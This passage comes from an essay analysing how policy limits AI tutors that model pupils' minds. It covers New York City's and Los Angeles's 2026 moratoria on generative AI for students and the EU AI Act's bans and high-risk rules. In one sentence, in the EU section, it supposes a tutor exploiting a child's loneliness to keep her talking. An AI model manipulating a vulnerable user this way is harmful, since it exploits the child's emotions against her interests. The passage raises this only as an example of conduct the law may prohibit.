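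With such tests and the limits on records in place, premise 6 looks weak as a claim about user models. It is stronger as a claim about the harm that worries Tollon and Wieczorek most, the gradual replacement of time with teachers and classmates, because no rule about records would prevent it. But a tutor that kept no record of Maya between lessons could also replace that time, so this part of the case for delay doesn't depend on theory of mind.

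### New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of AI (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). New York adopted a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from nursery classes to eighth grade (about age 13). It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Los Angeles adopted a one-year moratorium for all students.

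New York's ban covers tutors that respond to prompts, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban*, adds that the city is switching off Amira's AI features and blocking ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work. The ban has exceptions for pupils with disabilities, English learners and those on career courses such as computer science. Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in pilots of five products, including a maths tool, limited to 20 minutes a week, that has them explain their reasoning.

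Parents had campaigned for more. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson wanted the pause to include AI products that mine pupils' data. Bamberger reports in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* that campaigners cited privacy, cognitive development, creativity and the environment when they took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall.

The city's reasons overlapped with theirs. At a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need human connection and have to wrestle with hard problems themselves. He also said that companies shouldn't mine children's data for profit, and that no study had shown benefits for younger pupils except those sponsored by such companies. Schools chancellor Kamar Samuels objected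 to technologies that parents and teachers don't understand, including what information they collect. His objection is the closest to a concern about user models, but neither official gave theory of mind as a reason when announcing the policy.

The details of the policy also suggest that user models were not its target. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says the restrictions apply specifically to generative AI. An older kind of tutor that uses knowledge tracing to keep a detailed record of Maya's progress could therefore remain if it passed the city's reviews and stayed within the limits on screen time, but a generative tutor could not, even if it kept no record of her after each question.

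The city may also learn little about tutors for young children during the moratorium. The pilots involve only high school students, so they can't show how a tutor affects a ten-year-old. The group advising the city will deliver its recommendations in April 2027, about seven months into the school year. The city's software review currently checks privacy and security. The city plans to add checks for bias and teaching effectiveness, but none specifically for what a product infers about pupils.

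### The EU AI Act

Some rules in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, restrict what a system can do with theory of mind, though the Act doesn't mention it either. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A tutor that used a child's loneliness to keep her talking might break this rule, though a regulator would have to show that significant harm was at least likely.

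The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This is the measure that most directly limits attributing mental states to pupils, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confine it to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. A tutor may therefore use Maya's words, but not her typing rhythm, to infer that she is frustrated, whereas Fadel's proposal would forbid both inferences.

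Other educational uses are legal but "high-risk", so providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These uses include deciding who gets into a school and evaluating what pupils have learned, even if the system uses the results only to steer their learning. A tutor that marks Maya's answers and chooses her next lesson would probably count as high-risk. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

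Whether the high-risk rules apply to a system depends mainly on how a school uses it, not on how well it models its pupils. The one exception concerns systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, which can sometimes avoid the high-risk category, but not if they profile people. Adding a model of each pupil to such a system could therefore bring it under the stricter rules.
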